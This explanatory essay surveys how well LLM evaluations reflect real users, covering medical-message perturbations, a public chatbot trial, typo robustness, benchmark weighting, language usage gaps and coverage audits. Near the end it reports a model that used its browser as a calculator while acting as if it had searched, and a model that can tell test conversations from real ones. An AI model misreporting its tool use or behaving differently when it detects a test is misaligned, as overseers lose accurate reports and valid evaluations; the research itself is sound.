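Claude seems to have misunderstood the task in some of these replies. In one, it wrote as the uneducated man and explained that its own schooling had been practical. The prompt was just a biography followed by a question, so a model could take the biography as a character to play. The biographies were also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves before asking a question. The experiment is still relevant to assistants that remember personal details from earlier conversations, which may include a user's education.

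### Typos and tone in medical messages

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues studied changes to the wording of patients' questions. They used 61 questions from a cancer dataset and 147 from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They edited each question in nine ways, then had GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model answer it. Another model identified whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have a test.

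Models sometimes give different advice when they receive the same message twice. The researchers subtracted that variation, and the table shows what remained, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dramatic or "colourful" language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
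| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The figures in the last column have margins of error of nearly two points, so the order of the smaller ones is uncertain. Dramatic language did the most damage, and typos did less than the attention they get might suggest. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage. But in the paper, the figure of about 7% counts changes in both directions, and switches towards managing at home rose by closer to 5 points.

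Overall accuracy on these questions did not change, so some of the edits must have led models to correct earlier mistakes. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would not have shown that some patients were wrongly advised to stay at home.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases, where accuracy fell by about 7 points on edited versions. Typos, lower case and a change of the patient's gender all lowered accuracy by similar amounts. Such different edits would not usually have such similar effects, so something else the edited versions had in common may explain part of the fall.

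A doctor might also react to a patient's tone. In a follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared four models with 36 medical students and concluded that the models were more sensitive to style. They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original message predicts the decision on the edited one. Mutual information is low if decisions change at random, but also if they hardly vary. A model that never recommends managing at home, whatever the wording, is perfectly consistent and scores zero. The models in this study almost never recommended it, so their low scores may reflect caution more than sensitivity to tone.

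### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

These experiments change the text of a question but give the model all the information it needs to answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues instead let people decide what to type. Their randomised study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and stratified each group to match the country's population.

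Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday situations, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. One group used GPT-4o, another Llama 3, and a third Command R+, a model that searches the web. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group supplied 600 responses.

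When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

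The conversations show where the information got lost.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when alone | Names one while talking to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points were lost because the model never named a relevant condition in the conversation, often for lack of facts. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later.

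At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and users had to choose among them. Of the conditions users listed, 38.7% were relevant, which is hardly better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions. Clearer answers from the models might therefore have helped at least as much as fuller questions from users.

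The models' mistakes also contributed. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap between models and people may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to be right. The participants were also not ill. A real patient would care more about the answer, but would have to work out which facts matter without a written scenario.

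The study shows that ordinary adults find it hard to choose what to tell a chatbot and what to take from its reply. A test that assumes a complete question and an expert reader therefore leaves out far more people than just those with low literacy. Because the study's main results cover the population as a whole, they can't show how much worse people who read or write poorly do.

Existing tests were poor predictors of how well people did with the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the users' scenarios, and the models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions for a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients also did better than real users, and their results poorly predicted those of real users.

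### Do newer models cope better?

The participants used these models between August and October 2024, so the results may not hold for newer assistants. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether the people using them will do better. Results from 2026 differ by ability.

Improvement in handling spelling errors is hard to see. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typo in 10% of the words in questions from four benchmarks, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping it with the next letter in the word. The table shows average accuracy.

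| Model | Original | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

Misspellings reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy about as much as the older GPT-4o's when GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, and more when it reasoned at length first. Filler words such as "um" did almost no harm to the open-weight models in the study. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to misspelled words breaking into unusual tokens that attract the model's attention. Running a spell checker first did not reliably restore accuracy.

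Some of the lost accuracy was probably unavoidable, because most failures on the maths problems involved damaged numbers. If a typo turns 12 into 21, the question has a different answer, and a human reader would get it wrong too. The errors were also random, so the experiment is better evidence about typing slips than about poor spelling. People tend to repeat the same misspellings, such as "definately", and these will have appeared many times in the models' training data.

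A good score on clean text doesn't guarantee a good score on messy text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models could work out what users wanted from short requests. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean requests, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as they lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. Lower case did no measurable harm in this test, although it had affected medical advice. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between a model's size and its robustness to typos, and some small models scored slightly higher with typos than without them. A buyer whose customers misspell words would therefore have to test models on misspelled text.

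Newer models handle informal medical wording much better. The evidence comes from a dispute over another study in *Nature Medicine*, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. That study tested OpenAI's health assistant on 60 case descriptions by clinicians and reported that it underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 51.6% came from variants of only four of those descriptions. They gave all 60 to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in both the original wording and the style of a patient's message.

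| Wording | Model answers freely | Model must choose a letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| Patient's style | 78.7% | 84.4% |

Accuracy here is the percentage of recommendations with an acceptable level of urgency. Wording questions in a patient's style lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points when models answered in free text and raised it by nearly 3 when they answered multiple-choice questions. So informal wording is no longer a large problem for these models, at least in this kind of test.

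But the rewritten messages contained every fact in the originals, including laboratory results in half the cases. A physician checked them, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or urgency. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the difficulty that mattered in the study with real people, where half of the first messages left something out. Newer models may well be better at asking for missing facts or at making the right advice stand out. Neither experiment from 2026 tested this, because neither relied on a person to relay the facts to the model.

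A test's format can also hide an assistant's attempts to help. On the four clear emergencies, Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted 50% of free answers as not urgent enough, compared with 21% when the model had to choose a lettered answer. The free answers that fell short all told the patient to get care the same day, one level below the emergency department. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient first had to check or report. In a real conversation the patient could reply, but the test ended after one answer.

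Asking users about their situation could help those who don't know what to mention. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that people without medical training valued a chatbot that did this first, even when it delayed the answer by several turns. In the original test of ChatGPT Health, the model had to choose an answer even if it would normally have asked a question, so skill at asking questions could not improve its score.

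## Should an evaluation suite mirror real use?

A suite that differs from real use is at fault only if its builders, or the people who quote its scores, present it as representative of real use. Builders can reasonably weight conversations by how common they are, how well they distinguish between strong models, which user group they come from, or how much harm a bad answer could do.

### Four ways to set the weights

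Weighting tasks by frequency suits anyone who wants to know how well an assistant handles a typical conversation. Miller and Tang (2025) argue in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* that models should be judged on what people do with them instead of on abstract problem-solving. They derived six abilities, such as summarising text and reviewing someone's work, from job tasks in a survey of Danish workers, but could name a suitable existing benchmark for only four. They checked the six abilities against Anthropic's count of Claude prompts across 35,014 job tasks. In that count, the 100 most common tasks made up just over half of all use, so a fairly small test could cover half of what people ask.

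The other half of use is spread across nearly 35,000 tasks that such a test would skip. A bigger problem is that weighting tasks by frequency takes current usage patterns as given, even where they result from bad answers or a lack of internet access.

A developer choosing between two strong models needs tasks on which they differ. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that a benchmark on which every model scores above 90% gives no information about their relative capability. It therefore gives more weight to benchmarks on which the scores of the ten best recent models vary widely. "No information" is an overstatement, since a model that scores 99% makes a ninth as many mistakes as one that scores 91%, but larger differences in score are easier to measure.

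The comparison site Arena, then called LMArena, launched a ranking in November 2025 that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports that xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465 on general prompts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460, so Grok would win about 51% of votes between them. On expert prompts, Opus led 1545 to 1440, so it would win about 65% of votes.

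The main flaw in this approach is that a kind of request loses its weight once the leading models all handle it well, however many people depend on it. If a later model got worse at such requests, the test might not show it.

Equal weights for each group of users make the neglect of a small group visible. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put equal weights and population weights into one formula:

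weight of language l = n_l^τ / Σ n_k^τ,

where n_l is the number of people who speak language l, and the sum runs over all languages. With τ = 1, a language's weight is proportional to its speakers, and with τ = 0 every language counts the same. For two languages with 100 million and 1 million speakers, the smaller one gets 1% of the weight at τ = 1, 9% at τ = 0.5 and 50% at τ = 0.

The choice of τ affects which languages developers should improve support for first. Population weights (τ = 1) favour Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. Values between 0 and 1 favour languages such as Amharic and Yoruba, which have many speakers but poor language technology, and values near 0 favour very small languages such as Warlpiri. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark for language technology, reports results for both τ = 1 and τ = 0. It also includes a measure of inequality that is 0 when a system works equally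 well in every language, even if it works badly in all of them.

The effect of weighting groups equally depends on how the builder defines them. Counting each Arabic dialect as a separate language would multiply the weight of Arabic speakers. Small groups also tend to have few test items, so chance affects their scores more. *NFTBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on tasks involving digital ownership tokens, tried weighting its six categories equally. One category had only three tasks, so each of them counted for more than 5% of the total score. The top three models kept their ranks, but another fell from fourth to sixth.

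The case for weighting by harm is that scoring answers as right or wrong hides how bad the wrong ones are. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2, a model since superseded, write 20 scripts for a 2016 statistics competition, each to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three scripts failed to run, and eight did about as well as the middling human entrants. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, when an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large.

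The same results show how harm weights can go wrong. The average error of the 17 working scripts was about 19 billion standard deviations, almost all of it from two scripts, so the average can't be used to judge the other 15. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* found a similar problem in SWE-fficiency, the coding benchmark whose formula penalises near-failures, where one of the 498 tasks could supply a third of the sum that determines the score.

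The size of an error is also a poor measure of harm. Any analyst would notice an effect of 100 billion standard deviations, but an estimate that is off by half a standard deviation could end up in a hospital's guidelines. People have to judge how serious each kind of mistake would be, and they will disagree.

### The same two models under each rule

In this invented example, people use an assistant in English and Swahili.

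| Conversations | Share of use | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, everyday questions | 64% | 90 | 84 |
| English, hard coding problems | 8% | 50 | 65 |
| English, health | 8% | 80 | 70 |
| Swahili, all topics | 20% | 60 | 70 |

| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of use | 80.0 | 78.6 | A |
| Hard tasks only | 50.0 | 65.0 | B |
| Half for each language | 72.5 | 75.4 | B |
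| Harm, with health counting ten times | 80.0 | 75.0 | A |

In the harm row, a bad answer about health counts as ten times as damaging as any other, which raises health's weight from 8% to 47%. B would lead if the builder decided instead that bad answers in Swahili did ten times the damage, perhaps because those users had nowhere else to check.

Weights often matter much less than this. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, gives each scoring criterion a weight of 1, 3, 5 or 10 based on professional judgment. Replacing these with equal weights, or with weights ranging from 1 to 100, moved no model more than one place in the ranking. A builder can therefore try several weightings first and debate which to use only if the top model changes. But the criteria in that test all concern one profession, and models may differ more between languages or between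 everyday and expert questions.

### How current use reflects past neglect

People are more likely to use an assistant if they have access to it and it already works for them. Iscenko and colleagues sorted countries into fifths by conversations per person, adjusting for the popularity of Google's app in each country. The lowest fifth has about 17% of the population studied and 2% of conversations, while the highest has 11% of the population and 30% of conversations. If a test matched these shares of conversations, a person in the highest fifth would count roughly 20 times as much as one in the lowest. These figures exclude China and countries with fewer than a million people. Usage data also omits people who have never used AI.

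Differences in internet access explain part of the gap. Counting conversations per internet user instead of per person nearly triples the figure for sub-Saharan Africa, but does not close the gap with other regions. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), a Microsoft study of how many people use AI, estimates that 12% of Zambia's population uses it, but 34% of Zambians with internet access do. Across 15 economies where few people are online, an average of 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% elsewhere.

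The Google and Microsoft results are compatible if people who are online in poorer countries are as likely as anyone to try AI but use it less often. These people are probably also richer and better educated than their neighbours, so people who are still offline may not share their interest in AI.

The quality of the answers may matter too, though the evidence is weaker. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) compared countries whose main language has little text online with all others. In the first group, 9.9% of people used AI, compared with 21.3% in the second. After adjustment for income, electricity, internet access and age, a gap of about 2 percentage points remained, with 10% of people using AI where the statistical model predicted 12%.

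The gap could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four statistical methods gave ranges that include zero. The classification of countries is also rough. Benin counts as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is an official language in both.

In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled 54,841 regular users of Bing Copilot in 2024. They compared each language's share of use with the average score of 15 models on a standard knowledge test in that language. Languages in which the models scored below about 65 generally had less than a hundredth of the use English had, while other languages with higher scores were more common. African languages, which averaged 41, were almost absent.

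Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim, and their sampling may have produced part of the pattern. They took at most 250 users from each country, so a language spoken mainly in one country could make up only about half a percent of the sample, no matter how well models handled it. Spanish and French could have larger shares because they are spoken in many countries. They also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations, which would include people who tried the assistant in their own language and gave up.

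If quality does affect use, a test matched to current use can perpetuate past neglect. A developer who sees few Swahili conversations gives Swahili little weight, so improving the assistant's Swahili answers barely raises its score. The developer then has little incentive to improve them, and Swahili speakers get no new reason to use the assistant. In the invented example, A leads when Swahili makes up 20% of use. If better answers doubled the number of Swahili conversations, their share would rise to a third and B would lead by half a point.

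Weighting languages by their number of speakers avoids this loop, because the weights come from population estimates instead of logs. But it counts people who have no use for an assistant or no access to one.

### Failures that users don't report

Logs also don't show whether the assistant helped the people who did use it. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, leaving out immediate refusals and explicit or adversarial chats. Three language models tagged each conversation for 63 possible signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of the tags to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

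It labelled 62,557 conversations as failures. In 79% of them the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user noticed some problems but missed others. Typically the user left without a solution, accepted a confident but wrong answer, or got a plausible answer to a slightly different question.

The 79% figure overstates how often people overlook or tolerate a failure. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message, so any reaction would have gone unrecorded. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Some users who seemed to abandon the conversation may have had what they needed. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels, but both relied on the same summaries, so their agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy.

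The overall failure rate is uncertain too. The published figures imply that at least 57% of the one-message conversations failed, but the rate was 41.7% in a separate sample of 2,000 of them. When Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer those 2,000 prompts, the rate fell below 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, which was almost inevitable because the conversations had no second message.

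Even if only half of failures go unmentioned, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an assistant served its users. Some users also complain more than others. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can run the code and see it break. A test built from complaints would include many problems from programmers and few from people who believed a wrong answer about their pension.

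### What "best assistant" implies

The right target population depends on the claim a score has to support. A company that promises most of its customers a good answer needs a test weighted by what those customers ask. If it claims only that its new model is more capable than the last one, a test made of hard tasks is enough. A government that promises the same service in every official language needs a score for each, and should probably look at the lowest one before the average. A hospital that wants to call an assistant safe needs to know how often the assistant gives dangerous advice, which an average score can hide.

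Which assistant ranks as "best" depends on the users and tasks in the data behind the ranking. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI development. More than 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those. MiniMax-M1 came 19th overall but first in maths. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Somebody who needed help with spreadsheets could easily have chosen the wrong assistant from the overall ranking.

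The population behind a ranking can also change while the ranking keeps the same name. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this shifted the mix of prompts towards longer and harder ones and towards coding. Arena announced the change, but a reader who sees only that a model ranks first would not know about it.

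Jung and colleagues propose letting readers choose the categories and weights, and built a tool that recalculates the ranking to match. A clinic could use such a tool to give health questions most of the weight, but the votes on those questions would still come from Arena's visitors, not the clinic's patients.

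## How could coverage be audited?

An outsider who has a test's prompts and a published usage study can check whose use the test covers. The procedure below needs no private data, though private data would improve almost every step.

1. State the target population in one sentence that names a product, a place and a period.
2. Choose the strata before looking at any scores. An auditor who chooses them afterwards can keep redrawing the groups until a favoured model wins.
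3. Label the test prompts and the usage data with the same classifier, and check a random sample of both by hand.
4. Calculate each stratum's coverage ratio (test share divided by target share).
5. Measure the overall distance between the two mixes.
6. Score the model separately in each stratum, with a margin of error.
7. Reweight the strata to match the target population, and publish the new overall score beside the old one.
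8. Report what the audit could not find out.

If some tasks count for more than others, as in the Artificial Analysis index, the coverage ratio should use a stratum's share of the score weight instead of its share of the prompts. An auditor can apply the same steps to raters by counting people instead of prompts.

Outsiders usually can't run a classifier on a company's logs, but they can apply the company's published categories to the test prompts. Hicke and Tomlinson printed their full labelling instructions, so anyone could label a benchmark the same way and compare it with Bing Copilot usage. Liu and colleagues could label both the usage data and the test prompts because their climate questions were public. They allowed up to three ranked labels per question, weighted 3:2:1, so a question about how drought affects food prices could count towards both agriculture and economics.

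### An example with languages

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts with the same mix of languages as LMSYS-Chat-1M, the log from a model-comparison site. The target population is conversations with Google's Gemini app and AI Mode in April 2026.

| Language | Share of test | Share of target | Coverage ratio | Weight per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 78% | 34% | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 12% | 0.2 | 5.0 |
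| All others | 19.6% | 54% | 0.36 | 2.76 |

English has more than twice its proper share of prompts, while Spanish has a fifth of its proper share. The weight in the last column is the inverse of the coverage ratio, so after reweighting, one Spanish prompt counts as much as 11.5 English ones.

The usual measure of overall distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p_g and q_g are the shares of stratum g in the test and in the target, and m_g is the average of the two, then

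JSD = ½ Σ p_g log₂(p_g / m_g) + ½ Σ q_g log₂(q_g / m_g).

A stratum with a share of zero in one mix adds nothing to that mix's sum. The result is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they share no strata. Here it is 0.15. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the target would typically give about 0.0004, so chance can't explain the difference.

The divergence is hard to interpret alone, since the same data give 0.10 with natural logarithms and 0.39 with software that returns the square root. It also barely reflects the shortage of Spanish. If the auditor merged Spanish with the other languages, the divergence would fall only from 0.150 to 0.147, because nearly all of it comes from the excess of English. An auditor can use the divergence to compare several tests over the same strata, but needs the individual ratios to find a neglected group.

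Suppose a model then gets these results:

| Language | Correct answers | Score | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 663 of 780 | 85.0% | ±2.5 points |
| Spanish | 18 of 24 | 75.0% | ±17 points |
| All others | 137 of 196 | 69.9% | ±6.4 points |
| Overall, as tested | 818 of 1,000 | 81.8% | ±2.4 points |
| Overall, reweighted | | 75.6% | ±4.1 points |

Reweighting lowers the score by about 6 points and makes it less certain. The effective sample size shows how much information the uneven weights cost:

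n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1,000² / 2,236 ≈ 447,

where w_i is the weight of prompt i. The reweighted score is about as precise as one from 447 prompts in the right proportions. The auditor could instead discard prompts until the mix matched the target, but with only 24 in Spanish, that would leave 200.

The Spanish score could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low nineties, and reweighting can't narrow that range, so the auditor needs new data. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 288 Spanish prompts, or 264 more. Adding them would raise the effective sample size to 593, but adding 264 prompts in the other languages would raise it to 724, because those languages make up over half of the target. An auditor who wants a more precise overall score should therefore collect prompts in those languages first, while one who has to advise Spanish speakers should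 collect Spanish prompts.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one way to fill such gaps. Its test sets combine prompts from places where people ask real questions, prompts written by experts, and synthetic prompts for what is still missing. The builders keep about 65% of each set fixed so that scores remain comparable, and refresh the rest. They keep the prompts secret so that companies can't tune their models to them, but this also prevents an outside audit. Publishing the number of prompts in each stratum would allow most of the audit without revealing the prompts.

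### What reweighting cannot repair

An empty stratum has no score to reweight. If the test had no Spanish prompts, the auditor could only give a range. The other languages contribute 66.6 points to the overall score, and Spanish could add anything from 0 to 12, so the true figure would lie between 66.6% and 78.6%. Dropping Spanish and rescaling the other weights would give a single figure, but only by assuming that the model does as well in Spanish as it does in the other languages on average.

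Reweighting also assumes that the prompts in a stratum are typical of it. If six of the 24 Spanish prompts are riddles that hobbyists typed to compare models, riddles make up a quarter of the Spanish score however much weight Spanish gets. The "all others" group has the same problem. According to Zhao and colleagues, Chinese and Russian make up 5.2% of turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or just over a quarter of its turns in languages other than English and Spanish. After reweighting, Chinese and Russian would make up about 14% of the overall score, whatever their share of Gemini conversations. Arabic makes up almost 7% of Gemini conversations, but it could be missing from the test even though its group has a coverage ratio of 0.36.

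Classifier errors don't cancel out when an auditor uses the same classifier on test prompts and real prompts. Suppose health makes up 2% of a test and 10% of real use, so the true coverage ratio is 0.2. The classifier correctly labels 90% of health prompts but also labels 3% of other prompts as health.

| | True share | Share the classifier reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 2% | 4.7% |
| Real use | 10% | 11.7% |
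| Coverage ratio | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The false alarms make the gap look half as bad as it is. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct each share:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Auditors have to estimate classification error rates from hand-checked samples of both the test and the company's logs, since a tidy exam question is probably easier to classify than a rambling chat. Outsiders can check the test themselves but normally have to trust the company's figures for its logs.

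Some mismatches remain even in the language example, which compares turns from 2023 with conversations from 2026. Iscenko and colleagues also excluded enterprise use, so the reweighted score is weak evidence of how well a model serves office workers in Madrid.

### How strata multiply

Language alone gives three strata in this example. Crossing it with other attributes quickly produces far too many. With 24 topics, ten languages, two devices, four parts of the day and three levels of literacy, there are

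24 × 10 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 5,760 strata.

With 5,760 strata, a test of 1,000 prompts would leave at least 4,760 empty. Scoring each stratum to within about 10 points could take around 100 prompts, or 576,000 in all.

Outsiders also lack the target shares for most of these combinations, because companies tend to publish shares for one attribute at a time. If 12% of all conversations are in Spanish and half of all conversations take place on phones, Spanish conversations on phones could be anything from 0 to 12% of the total.

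Survey researchers often use raking when they have separate totals for each category but no table of the combinations. They adjust the weights to match the published language totals, then the device totals, and repeat until both fit. The result can mislead if a combination has problems of its own. A model might handle Spanish well and phone messages well, yet fail on Spanish typed on a phone without accents. An auditor can therefore use raking for the overall score and collect extra prompts for the few combinations where there is a specific reason to expect trouble.

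### Looking for gaps without fixed categories

An audit that divides data into categories will miss differences those categories don't describe. Zhao and colleagues avoided categories by training a copy of the small model Llama-2 7B on each of several datasets, then measuring how much probability each copy assigned to the opening prompts in the other datasets. If one dataset covers another, a model trained on the first should predict the second well. Excluding the models trained on OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, the WildChat model predicted those two datasets best.

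This suggests that WildChat contains a wide range of prompts, but not that it contains them in realistic proportions. A log can include some of everything and still consist mostly of creative writing. WildChat is also much larger than most of the datasets in the comparison, which may have helped its model. The method also requires the text of both datasets, so outsiders can't use it to compare a test with a company's private logs.

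Another approach converts prompts into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) did this for two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, and 9,089 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.19 to each other but less than 0.06 to the users' prompts. Low similarity alone can't show that a benchmark is flawed, because a test of harmful requests should differ from ordinary use, and the paper acknowledges that such a benchmark could still resemble real attacks.

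A model can also try to tell tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by OpenAI in June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real or as evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in every group of conventional tests. Much of this difference came from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The result shows how artificial the tests look, but it doesn't show which users they leave out.

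Stanford researchers looked for gaps in HELM, a benchmark suite they published in 2022, without using usage logs. They listed possible scenarios by task, language, and the subject, author and period of the text. Then they chose some to test and stated what was missing, such as question answering in neglected English dialects. Such a list can include people who have never used an assistant and so don't appear in any log. However, it doesn't show how many people each gap affects, so an auditor needs usage data to decide which gaps matter most.

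*BenchBrowser* (2026) searches existing benchmarks for items that match a use described in ordinary words. Its developers based some trial searches on real uses from Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising private conversations. A town council could search for questions about housing benefit before relying on a general score. If the search found nothing, staff would still have to check that the tool hadn't missed relevant items.

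### Using private logs without publishing them

Companies can measure their own traffic without releasing it. In the system that Iscenko and colleagues used, software first removes personal details from each conversation. A language model writes a short summary, the software discards the original text, and another program groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group and assigns it to an official category of work or daily activity.

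The researchers tested the system by generating artificial conversations for known categories and measuring how often it identified the right category. They also compared its labels with human ratings. Artificial conversations are probably clearer than real ones, and the filter that removes personal details also removes health information, which may make some health conversations harder to recognise. Outsiders can read about these checks but can't repeat them on the logs.

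Companies can also look for problems that no category anticipates. OpenAI has had models search past conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, then look for a cause in ChatGPT's behaviour. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's rules for its models. However, this method will miss people who believe a wrong answer and leave satisfied.

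A company's main advantage over an outsider is that it can count combinations of characteristics. It knows the time and often the device of each conversation, so it could calculate the share of Spanish health questions that people ask on phones at night. An outsider has only public logs, donated histories and the totals the company publishes. The company could narrow this gap by running an outsider's classifier on its logs and returning only the counts.

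Outsiders usually test a model through its API, while most people use an app with its own instructions, tools and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns against assuming that the two perform alike. Even an API test with perfect coverage could therefore measure a different product from the one most people use.

### Reports from a community

Data donation supplies real conversations, but researchers still have to guess what each person wanted. MonitrLLM, an open-source browser extension by Ojewale and colleagues, lets users report this themselves through a form with five fields: a description of the conversation, its purpose, how it went, a link to it, and a rating from 1 to 5. The system retrieves the conversation from the link and stores it with the answers. Users need no account and can view or delete their reports at any time.

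Other groups can change the questions or connect the form to a different assistant. A patients' association could ask whether the person was using a screen reader.

In the pilot with college students, conversations of more than one turn failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges. The researchers counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating indicated one. Long conversations may therefore often be a sign of trouble, though a company might read them as a sign of interest. But hard tasks also take more turns, so length itself may not be the cause.

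These reports can't supply the target shares for an audit, because the researchers asked students to submit conversations worth reflecting on and to leave out sensitive ones. Common but dull uses and embarrassing health questions would therefore be under-reported. MonitrLLM is better suited to finding out why an assistant fails a known group, once other data have shown how large that group is.

### Tests built on real traffic

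OpenAI has built some of its safety tests from production traffic, the conversations people have with its released products. In the 2025 system card for GPT-5, the report published with the model, OpenAI called the conversations in its Production Benchmarks "representative of production data". The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) more precisely calls them representative of challenging examples from that data, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI had deliberately chosen cases that its existing models handled badly. A test can therefore consist entirely of real conversations without matching the mix of conversations in any real population.

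OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) already listed separate evaluations for challenging and representative prompts. For the representative evaluation, Williams and colleagues take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for problems such as sexual content or false claims about using a tool. After the release, they repeat the check on real traffic to see how well the earlier results predicted it.

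The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, the method did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same. One behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, was 21 times as common as predicted.

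The sample excludes temporary chats, business and API use, any conversation with an attached file, and people who opted out of model training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also excluded conversations that weren't purely text. These exclusions leave a mechanic who photographs a worn part outside the "representative" population.

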